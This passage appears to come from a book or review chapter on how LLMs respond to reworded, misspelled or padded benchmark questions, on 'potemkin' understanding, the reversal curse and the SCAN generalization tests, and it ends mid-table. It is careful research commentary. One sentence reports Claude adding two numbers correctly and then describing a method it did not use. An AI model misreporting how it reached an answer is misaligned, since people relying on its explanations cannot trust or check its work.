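Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied a much wider range of edits to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are GSM8K and HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Llama and Qwen families. The edits fall into four groups:

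- *Word-level changes* introduce typos, delete common words such as "the", insert extra spaces, or split and merge words.
- *Padding* adds five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- *Augmentation* adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- *Paraphrasing* changes the vocabulary, the grammar or both. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases.

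The results mean little if the edits change the questions' meaning. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if a reader could still work out the same answer. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level edits, and it flagged only five in which the edit had damaged something crucial, such as the phrase "greater than". Three human experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time. The experts also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

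A different definition gives a lower figure. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool for making such edits and uses a model to rate whether the edited text means the same as the original. The model rated 74% of word-level edits as keeping the meaning. Tran used only six short texts, but the gap between the two figures suggests that an edit can leave a question answerable while making it noticeably different.

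The table gives the results for five of the eight models on the multiple-choice tests. Each loss is in percentage points and comes from the most damaging edit in its group.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 78.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% | 66.4% | 43.5% |
| Word-level changes | −6.5 | −9.3 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −9.4 |
| Padding | −1.9 | −0.8 | −5.4 | −6.7 | −21.6 |
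| Augmentation | −1.6 | −4.8 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.4 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues' headline figure is a loss of up to about 21%. The largest loss in the table was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that some replies contained no usable answer, since the scoring accepted only a letter inside a special tag. Similarly, on HumanEval, word-level edits lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the prompt's broken spacing into its programs, which then wouldn't run.

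Some large losses have no such explanation. On GSM8K, padding took Qwen3 32B from 65.1% to 20.5% with no obvious corruption of its answers. On the same benchmark, Llama 3.3 70B gained almost 12 points from augmentation. Combining edits usually lowered scores further. Qwen3 8B lost up to about 45% when the researchers applied two edits in turn to MMLU questions.

### Typos and paraphrases

Typos lowered most models' scores far more than paraphrases did. On the multiple-choice tests, scores for the eight models fell by 4.3 to 9.3 points when the questions contained typos. With the worst kind of paraphrase, seven of the eight lost no more than 1.2 points, and two Llama models did slightly better with every kind. The exception was GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points with paraphrasing and 9.3 with typos.

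If a model understood only case by case, having learned its answers together with the wording of the questions, a thorough paraphrase should lower its accuracy a great deal. Typos test something else, because a misspelled word reaches the network as a string of word pieces it has rarely seen, and the model may have trouble working out what the question is. Similarly, we wouldn't conclude that a person who struggles to read a blurred exam paper doesn't know the subject.

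By default, each word also had a 50% chance of getting a typo, so a question might begin "Whcih planet is clsoest to teh Sun". Romanou and colleagues did not test people on the same garbled text, so we don't know how much of the loss is specific to models. They also offer explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing that are less favorable to the models. GPT-4o's paraphrases may be more standard and therefore easier than the originals, or models may do better with text that a model wrote.

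Even small losses can change which model appears to be best. A single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, and padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed it most. The order changes even if only two closely ranked models swap places, and Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B started less than two points apart. This result is a good reason not to choose a model for a one-point lead, but it doesn't mean that edits often make a weak model look strong.

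### Whether reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether writing out its reasoning helps Claude Opus 4.5 recover from changes such as typos, using three of the most damaging word-level edits. With written reasoning, the edits lowered its accuracy from 93.0% to 90.6%, a loss of 2.4 points. Without it, they lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall but reduced the loss by only about a seventh. The edits also made the reasoning slightly worse, according to a model that graded it, and wrong answers were more common when the reasoning was worse.

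In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GPT-5.4 showed the opposite effect. Keyboard typos lowered its average score across four tests by about nine points in standard mode and about 15 in thinking mode, although the two modes scored almost equally well on clean text. The difference is uncertain because each test had only 100 questions, but neither result supports the idea that longer reasoning removes sensitivity to surface errors.

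Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computing costs, so they describe its Brittlebench results as a lower bound on how well it can do. They also ran each version of each question only once, so some of the answers that changed may have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both commercial models. Brittlebench is therefore better evidence of how sensitivity varies with the type of edit than of how sensitive the best current models are.

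### Separating difficulty from brittleness

An ordinary score doesn't show whether a model fails because some questions are too hard or because it is sensitive to wording. Suppose two models each answer four questions, with each question worded four ways. The table lists the results for the four wordings in order, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
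| Question 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Question 2 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Question 4 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |

Both models score 75% on each wording, so a benchmark with one fixed wording would give them the same score. But Model A misses the same question every time, while Model B misses a different question under each wording.

Romanou and colleagues separate the two patterns by splitting the variance, a standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the wording. Then

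Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

To get the first term on the right, we average each question's results over its wordings and measure how much those averages differ between questions. This is the part due to difficulty. For the second term, we measure how much the results for each question vary between wordings, and then average over questions. This is the part due to wording. Brittleness is its share of the total:

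brittleness = E_D[Var_P(Y | D)] / Var(Y)

The variance of a set of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones times the proportion of zeros, so the total variance for each model is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Model A's averages for the four questions are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.1875. Its results for each question are the same in every wording, so its brittleness is 0 / 0.1875 = 0. Model B averages 0.75 on every question, so none of its variance comes from differences in difficulty. Its results for each question have a variance of 0.1875 across wordings, so its brittleness is 0.1875 / 0.1875 = 1.

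In Brittlebench, wording accounted for about half of the variance in performance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, but difficulty mattered more than wording on the other four multiple-choice tests.

Brittleness measures the share of the variance that comes from wording, not the amount, so a very good model can have a high brittleness. If Model A learned the answer to Question 4 but still missed it in one wording, it would be right 15 times out of 16. The total variance would fall to about 0.059, of which about 0.047 would come from wording, so its brittleness would rise from 0 to 0.8 even though the model had improved. Brittleness also depends on which edits the researchers choose, since harsher ones raise it. And because the researchers ran each version only once, the part attributed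 to wording includes any random variation between runs, so it is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

Average scores can hide brittleness, because an edit may make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in a science test. Overall accuracy barely changed, but about fifty answers changed for each model. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems that answer questions about pathology slides were just as accurate when the questions were paraphrased, but 8–23% of their answers changed.

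### Synonyms and grammar

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) concluded, less reassuringly, that LLMs rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract linguistic competence. They tested 23 models on MMLU, the reading test SQuAD and clinical questions. A Llama model made two new versions of each test, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and grammar changes by 1.6. Synonyms also lowered scores more than grammar changes did on the other two tests, though the gap was smaller.

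Their own example makes this hard to accept. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. In the synonym version, it becomes "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", becomes "Anticipation-benefit". Neither new phrase is an established term. A psychology student might guess the right option from its meaning, but the edit removed information that the original question provided. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so. They don't report having people check that the meaning survived.

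Both projects tested Llama 3.3 70B, so their results can be roughly compared. Its score fell by 9.3 points on MMLU when Kostić and colleagues substituted synonyms, but by only 0.8 points across six tests, including MMLU, when Brittlebench changed the vocabulary. The mix of questions differs, but a gap this large suggests that much of the larger drop comes from how the synonyms were chosen.

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. They take this as evidence that size doesn't make models more robust. But the smallest models had little to lose, since one scored 13.3% on the original questions and another 25.7%, about what guessing would give. Removing the name "Hierarchy of needs" from a question hurts only a model that had learned what the name refers to. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

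### Flipped answers and where they arise

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made much gentler edits to 677 GSM8K problems. They either replaced the characters' names or changed how the numbers were written, such as "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three small models, each with seven or eight billion weights, and counted a *flip* whenever a model solved the original problem but failed on the edited version.

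| | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are surprisingly high for edits that no reader would notice. However, they count only changes from right to wrong, so they overstate the net loss if some wrong answers became right. The models also had to put their final answer after a special marker, and some flips may be failures to do this rather than mathematical mistakes. Scoring had a large effect in *Text2NGAC* (2026), which tests a system that turns written access rules into formal policies. When the researchers reworded the rules, about half of the apparent collapse in one version's performance came from strict matching of the output rather than failure at the task.

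Han and colleagues then looked for the source of the flips inside the networks. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activity at each layer into a guess at the next token, to find the first layer where the original and edited problems led to different guesses. In all three models, the guesses diverged earlier for flipped problems than for the rest. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, they diverged at layer 9.1 on average for flipped problems and 11.6 for the others. After that point, the difference between the two runs also grew at more of the layers for flipped problems (62% compared with 55% in Mistral). But this predicted flips only weakly.

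They also tried to reverse the flips through *activation patching*. While a model processed the edited problem, they replaced its activity at one layer with its activity from the original problem, at the tokens where the two problems differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 of 60 flipped problems for Llama, three of 60 for Mistral and none of 60 for Qwen. In Llama, the effect of the edit apparently passed through a narrow part of the network, and the later layers could finish the problem once that part was restored. In the other two models, the effect seems to have spread more widely.

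The Llama result fits the idea that a model can have a sound procedure and fail to use it. It isn't proof, because activity copied from a successful run may contain part of the solution. Repairs that didn't copy the activity for each problem were much less successful. When Han and colleagues calculated the average difference between original and edited runs and applied it as a general correction, they fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

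### Tests of newer models

Rewording a question sometimes has no clear effect on newer models' answers. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied choices between a person or animal at little risk and an object in danger of damage. In one case, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must say which it would deal with first. To check whether their results depended on wording, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite all 285 questions and kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as equivalent. Four models from 2026 then answered each rewrite four times. Changes in the share of answers that put the person or animal first ranged from −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and none was statistically reliable.

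That is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. For the model with the largest change, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 10. The figures are also averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Because the questions have no correct answer, the experiment tests the stability of preferences rather than knowledge.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, most from the second half of 2026, on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. It grouped 544 questions into families of four close variants and put each question to each model six times. From these runs, it estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models answered 96–98% of individual questions correctly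 but passed this stricter test on only 80.5–92.4% of families. The weakest models did far worse, and one passed on only 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable when a test requires 16 successes. A model that was right 98% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 in a row about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72). The best models did better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular questions or families. Their errors are more like those of Model A, which kept missing one question, than those of Model B, which were scattered.

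Some variants in this test change details of the question, and therefore its answer, rather than only rewording it. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed on it. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a current model fails on an ordinary rewording. Problems of visual perception also caused 73% of the wrong answers. But the results do show that the best models of late 2026 can still solve one version of an easy task and fail on a similar one.

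### Stable answers without systematic understanding

A model could pass every test of this kind and still have only pointwise understanding. Someone could extend LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances, with a program that recognises any way of asking how far an object falls in two seconds. LOOK-UP would then give the same answer to a formal question, a casual one and one full of typos. Its brittleness would be zero, but it would still have no answer for 2.5 seconds. Stability under rewording shows that an answer doesn't depend on particular wording, but the answer may still be unconnected to the answers to other questions.

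Developers can also train for stability directly. Kostić and colleagues suggest training models on reworded questions, or penalising them when their answers to equivalent questions differ. This might make a model more useful, but it could do so by attaching more wordings to each stored answer. A high score on a rewording test would then be weaker evidence that the model understands the subject.

A model's answers can also be too consistent. In the riddle experiments by Fascendini and colleagues, a small edit changed the correct answer, but the models often still gave the old one. A researcher who measured only consistency would have counted these errors as successes. To find out whether a model follows the meaning of a question, researchers need to pair edits that should not change the answer with edits of a similar size that should.

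## Experiments that test one concept in several ways

A model can answer every wording of a question correctly and still be unable to do anything else with the subject. Researchers can check for this by testing several abilities that usually come with a concept. Someone who knows that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables can use that knowledge to define the form, tell a haiku from other short poems, write one, and repair one that has a line missing. These abilities should tend to go together in a model that understands haiku systematically. A correct definition is little evidence of the other abilities if the model understands only case by case.

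Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly replied that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line in a four-line poem. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

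"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" uses the term *potemkin* for a failure in which a model passes a test that would show that a person has a concept, but then uses the concept in a way that no such person would. The term comes from the fake villages that, according to legend, the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin built to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why exams work for people

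An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet teachers infer from a good result that a student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this inference is reasonable because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will expose the mistake.

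To simplify, suppose everyone holds one of three ideas of what a haiku is. The table shows how someone with each idea would judge three poems, and how an imaginary model judges them.

| | 5-7-5 syllables, about snow | 4-6-4 syllables | 5-7-5 syllables, about a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct idea (5-7-5) | haiku | not a haiku | haiku |
| Mistaken idea (5-8-5) | not a haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
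| Mistaken idea (any three lines) | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| The model | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |

The snow poem and the 4-6-4 poem are enough to test a person, because anyone who judges both correctly has neither of the mistaken ideas and will also judge the train poem correctly. The model also judges the first two correctly, but it rejects the train poem.

To state this in general, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of texts from X such that, for every f in F_h,

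if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on every text in S but differs from it on at least one other text. Each text on which they differ is a potemkin. In the table, S contains the snow poem and the 4-6-4 poem, and the train poem is the potemkin.

If F_l is the set of interpretations that LLMs might have, keystone sets are a valid test of LLMs when F_l = F_h, or more generally when every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h. An exam written for people therefore can't show that a model understands a subject unless models misunderstand it only in ways that people do. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on others of the same kind, but most people who use models want them for other tasks.

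### Defining, recognising, writing and editing

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve are literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme (a near rhyme). Nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept and got 94.2% of the definitions right. Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone, and then tested whether the model could use the concept in three ways:

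- *Classification.* The model says whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases.
- *Generation.* The model writes a new example that meets certain constraints. For instance, an example of a literary technique might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
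- *Editing.* The model changes an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept, such as by filling a gap in a haiku.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, counting only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
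| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification failure rates, 55% overall, are twice the share of questions that models got wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled these rates, but not those for generation and editing, so that guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 100%. Readers who take the doubled figures for ordinary error rates will think the models did worse than they did. Without the doubling, models failed to apply concepts they had just defined in 28–40% of cases across the three tasks. Each model's generation rate is based on at most 32 answers and has a standard error of about nine points, so most of the differences between models on that task could be due to chance.

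The differences between subjects are larger. These figures are averages of the seven models' error rates:

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were best at recognising examples and worst at constructing them. The pattern reversed for biases, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in generating or editing examples. This may be evidence that recognising and constructing are separate abilities in these models.

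However, the tasks also varied in difficulty. An outcome of a game is *Pareto optimal* if no player can do better without another doing worse. To generate an example, a model had to write a game with nine outcomes, a set number of them Pareto optimal, and sometimes with eighteen payoffs that were all different. A student who understood the concept could easily make a mistake. In the bias classification task, each correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists on a question such as whether the writer of a Reddit post was being cynical about other people's motives, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

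### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give these tasks to people, so we don't know how many mistakes people would make after defining the same concepts correctly. In response, they give examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered incorrectly, though any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. The researchers chose such examples because they were strange, so the examples don't show how common these errors are.

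A more basic objection is that people can also define concepts they can't use, as when a student memorises a definition for an exam. If that is common, a definition isn't a keystone for people, and the same failure in a model isn't especially inhuman.

Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a keystone may need more than a definition. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify up to four examples correctly, then checked whether it would get ten more right. When the model only had to define the concept correctly, it got all ten right 19% of the time. When it also had to classify four examples correctly, this rose to 40%.

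They describe the gain as modest, which is fair if we would expect nearly everyone who passed the longer test to get the rest right. But the result counts against the view that the models understood purely case by case. If each answer had an independent 72% chance of being correct, ten in a row would be correct about 4% of the time, and success on four earlier examples would not make later answers any more likely to be correct. The correct answers must therefore cluster in particular concepts or models. The models probably had a fairly good grasp of some concepts and a poor grasp of others that they could define equally well.

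People also have gaps between what they can explain and what they can do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. They had used these devices for years but overestimated how much they knew about them. This is the reverse of a potemkin, because people could use the devices but not explain them. The study didn't measure how often people state a rule correctly and then break it in an easy case.

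Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, compared models with people directly on a simpler ability. They wrote 40 short comprehension questions. One gave the sentence "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Seven models answered every question three times in each of two formats, one of which asked for a one-word answer. The 400 human participants each answered half of the questions, also three times per question.

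ChatGPT-4 got 83% right and the next best models 66%, while the seven models as a group did no better than chance. When asked each question three times, Google's Bard gave the same answer every time to only 66% of them. People were more accurate and more consistent, but only 51 of the 400 tested got everything right. A few mistakes on easy questions therefore don't show that someone lacks the concepts involved.

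Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a real understanding of language, but their questions weren't entirely clear-cut. For half of them, the expected answer was "no" simply because the text didn't mention the event. For example, one text states that Alice hugged Donna, and the question is whether anyone hugged Alice. A careful reader might say that we can't tell. The results are also out of date, because the models are from the winter of 2023–24. The best models of late 2026 rarely miss the easy questions set by Kelly and colleagues.

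### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who thinks a haiku has an eight-syllable line. Or it may have conflicting ideas, which would make its answers harder to predict. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed the same model each text and asked whether it was an example.

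GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. On game theory, Claude's two answers disagreed 52% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. But the average for all nine models was only 11%, and the models that write out their reasoning were more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with itself in 2% of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in under 2%. (Mancoridis and colleagues doubled these figures as well, and the ones here are the ordinary rates.)

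"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" takes the results as evidence that potemkins come from incoherent ideas as well as mistaken ones. Incoherence is a plausible cause for GPT-4o, but it can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, which is possible because a model with the same wrong idea every time would pass the consistency test. Claude contradicted itself often but had the lowest error rates in editing and generation.

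Mancoridis and colleagues also built an automatic test that works for any subject. When a model answered a question from the MMLU benchmark correctly, they had it write five related questions, answer them, and write a slightly wrong version of each answer. The model then graded both versions without being told which was which, and the researchers counted every grade that differed from the expected one.

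In one case, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they were third cousins. This answer was correct, but the model marked it wrong when grading it. On average, 31% of grades differed from what they should have been, with rates from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

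Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model gives an answer and later rejects it, one of the two judgments must be mistaken, but the test misses wrong answers that the model later accepts. The errors it does find needn't be misunderstandings of the concept. The grading instructions required the model to reject an answer if any of its reasoning was faulty, and half of the answers contained errors that were meant to be subtle. A person who understands percentages can still miss a slip in someone else's arithmetic. The 31% is better read as a lower bound on mistakes of all kinds.

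### What is behind the facade

Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkin understanding as an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann reply that GPT-4o's understanding in the rhyme example was not entirely an illusion, since it could explain the scheme and identify the error in its own line. In people, the abilities to explain a procedure, carry it out and spot mistakes in it usually go together, because the same principles guide all of them. Queloz and Beckmann think these abilities may rely on separate mechanisms in an LLM. Claude, for example, can add two numbers correctly and then describe a method it didn't use. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model that has one of these abilities also has the others.

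In their view, GPT-4o understood the rhyme scheme well enough to explain it, but this understanding did not control what it wrote. They also point out that we can't tell from its answers whether it lacked the means to apply the scheme or had them and failed to use them properly.

This is a good reason to avoid the word "illusion", but the rhyme example supports it less well than it appears to. The researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", which already picked out the two words that mattered. GPT-4o could answer from how they sound, without knowing what ABAB means. It would have been more impressive if the model had noticed from the finished poem that it broke the scheme. The consistency test is closer to this. GPT-4o did sometimes reject its own examples there, though the cousin case shows that the rejection can be the mistake.

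The disagreement also matters less in practice than in theory, because both sides accept that an LLM may explain a concept correctly and still be unable to apply it.

### Explaining and acting in newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models tested in the potemkin benchmark. Related experiments on newer models use different tasks, so we can't use them to check whether the original error rates have fallen, but several find similar gaps.

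*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out the rules of invented physical worlds, rewrite them in a form that could be applied, and predict what would happen in new situations. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. In both of Claude's failures, it stated the rules correctly but left out or distorted one when rewriting them, and it passed the other checks. These failures look more like slips in converting the rules from one form to another than like missing concepts, although fifteen trials are too few to estimate how often such slips happen.

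Two smaller OpenAI models had more trouble in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), which tested them on markets where firms compete by choosing their locations. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19–33% of cases, depending on the prompt, but turned its description into correct action only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better. With one kind of prompt, it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out in 25.9%, which the paper interprets as closing the gap between description and action.

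The paper's figures suggest otherwise, since they include a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The figures are consistent if there were 27 cases and the gap counts those in which the model described a correct strategy but didn't carry it out. The model would then have described a correct strategy in seven cases and carried one out in seven, but done both in only three. It would have described a correct strategy without following it in four cases, and carried one out without describing it in another four. Equal totals therefore don't show that a model succeeds at both tasks in the same cases, so researchers have to compare the results case by case.

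Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared how often LLMs' choices succeeded with how often their explanations were correct, and found gaps in both directions. In one experiment, LLMs chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a computer, to make the resulting software run better. They could see little of what was happening in the hardware. Their choices succeeded more often than their explanations were correct, by 31 percentage points. In the other experiment, the models adjusted the settings used to train a machine-learning system and could see much more of what was going on. Their explanations were correct more often than their choices succeeded, by 30 points.

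The combined difference of 61 points is imprecise (95% confidence interval 33 to 91) and comes from only two kinds of task. People also show both patterns. A cook may know that resting meat improves it but be wrong about why, and a doctor may diagnose a disease correctly without being able to cure it. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that an LLM's advice works for the reasons the LLM gives. The explanations were equally coherent in both experiments, so a reader could not have used them to predict which kind of failure would occur.

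The same problem arises in tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and will do. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, distinguish predicting another agent's behaviour from adapting to it. They report that doing well at one doesn't imply doing well at the other, and that models can struggle to adapt even to partners who behave in very simple ways.

### Facts that should go together

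We can also test whether a model's judgments about related facts are consistent. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines judgments about how plausible an event is. Such judgments help with *coreference*, which means recognizing that two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up before he went to school". If a model finds it plausible that a baker or a teacher would knit a scarf, it should also find it plausible that a person would. Porada found that systems based on language models often judged such specific and general cases inconsistently. This result comes from a 2021 study of RoBERTa, a much smaller model than today's LLMs, so it is mainly of historical interest.

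Porada's criticism of the tests themselves has held up better. Coreference benchmarks define coreference differently and rank the same models in different orders. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another, it may understand coreference only in some cases, or the two benchmarks may be measuring different things. The same caution applies to any experiment that tests one concept in several ways.

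The best-known failure to connect related facts is the *reversal curse*, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". For example, GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but was much less likely to name Tom Cruise when asked who her son was. Across many celebrities and their parents, it answered 79% of the questions correctly when asked for the parent and 33% when asked for the child.

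These figures are for a model from 2023, and a current model with internet access could look up the answer. Researchers have reduced the problem by including reversed text in training. But most LLMs still learn by predicting the next token, and practice at predicting "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" doesn't automatically teach a model to predict the names in the opposite order.

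The reversal curse applies to facts that a model must recall from training. When the prompt stated that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, even the models of 2023 could work out who her son was. They could therefore understand the relation in both directions, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity requires, but their recall of particular facts tended to work in only one. Human memory can be one-way too. Someone who learns French vocabulary only by recalling the English word for each French one will often get stuck when speaking French.

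## Experiments on recombining known parts

Since an LLM's training data may include almost any ordinary combination of words, researchers often use artificial languages to test whether networks can recombine what they have learned. They invent a few words and rules, train a network from scratch on some of the resulting sentences, and test it on sentences they left out of the training data.

### SCAN

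*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known language of this kind. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each of which translates into exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's LLMs, and varied which commands they held out for testing.

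| Commands kept back for the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations that use "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations that use "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks were trained many times on "turn left" or "jump", but only as a command by itself. They handled new combinations with "turn left" because other commands, such as "walk left", had also taught them when to produce LTURN. They did worse with "jump" because they had produced JUMP only in reply to that single word. After a network was also trained on eight combinations with "jump", it got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. It was therefore learning something general, but gradually, whereas someone who knows what "twice" means needs no examples of "jump twice".

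The comparison with people is a little unfair, since English speakers already know that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", and the networks' training included nothing to show this. But even successful networks made strange mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Later systems reached nearly perfect scores on SCAN. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), many of them needed extra training data or special designs that nobody has shown to work on a larger scale. Vegner and colleagues write that a high score may be weak evidence of systematicity, because other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks can produce one without it.

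### A network that practises recombining

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training rather than the design of the network. Their test uses nonsense words that stand for coloured discs or for ways of arranging them. This is a shortened version:

| Instruction | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
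| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| lug blicket wif kiki dax | red blue green blue |

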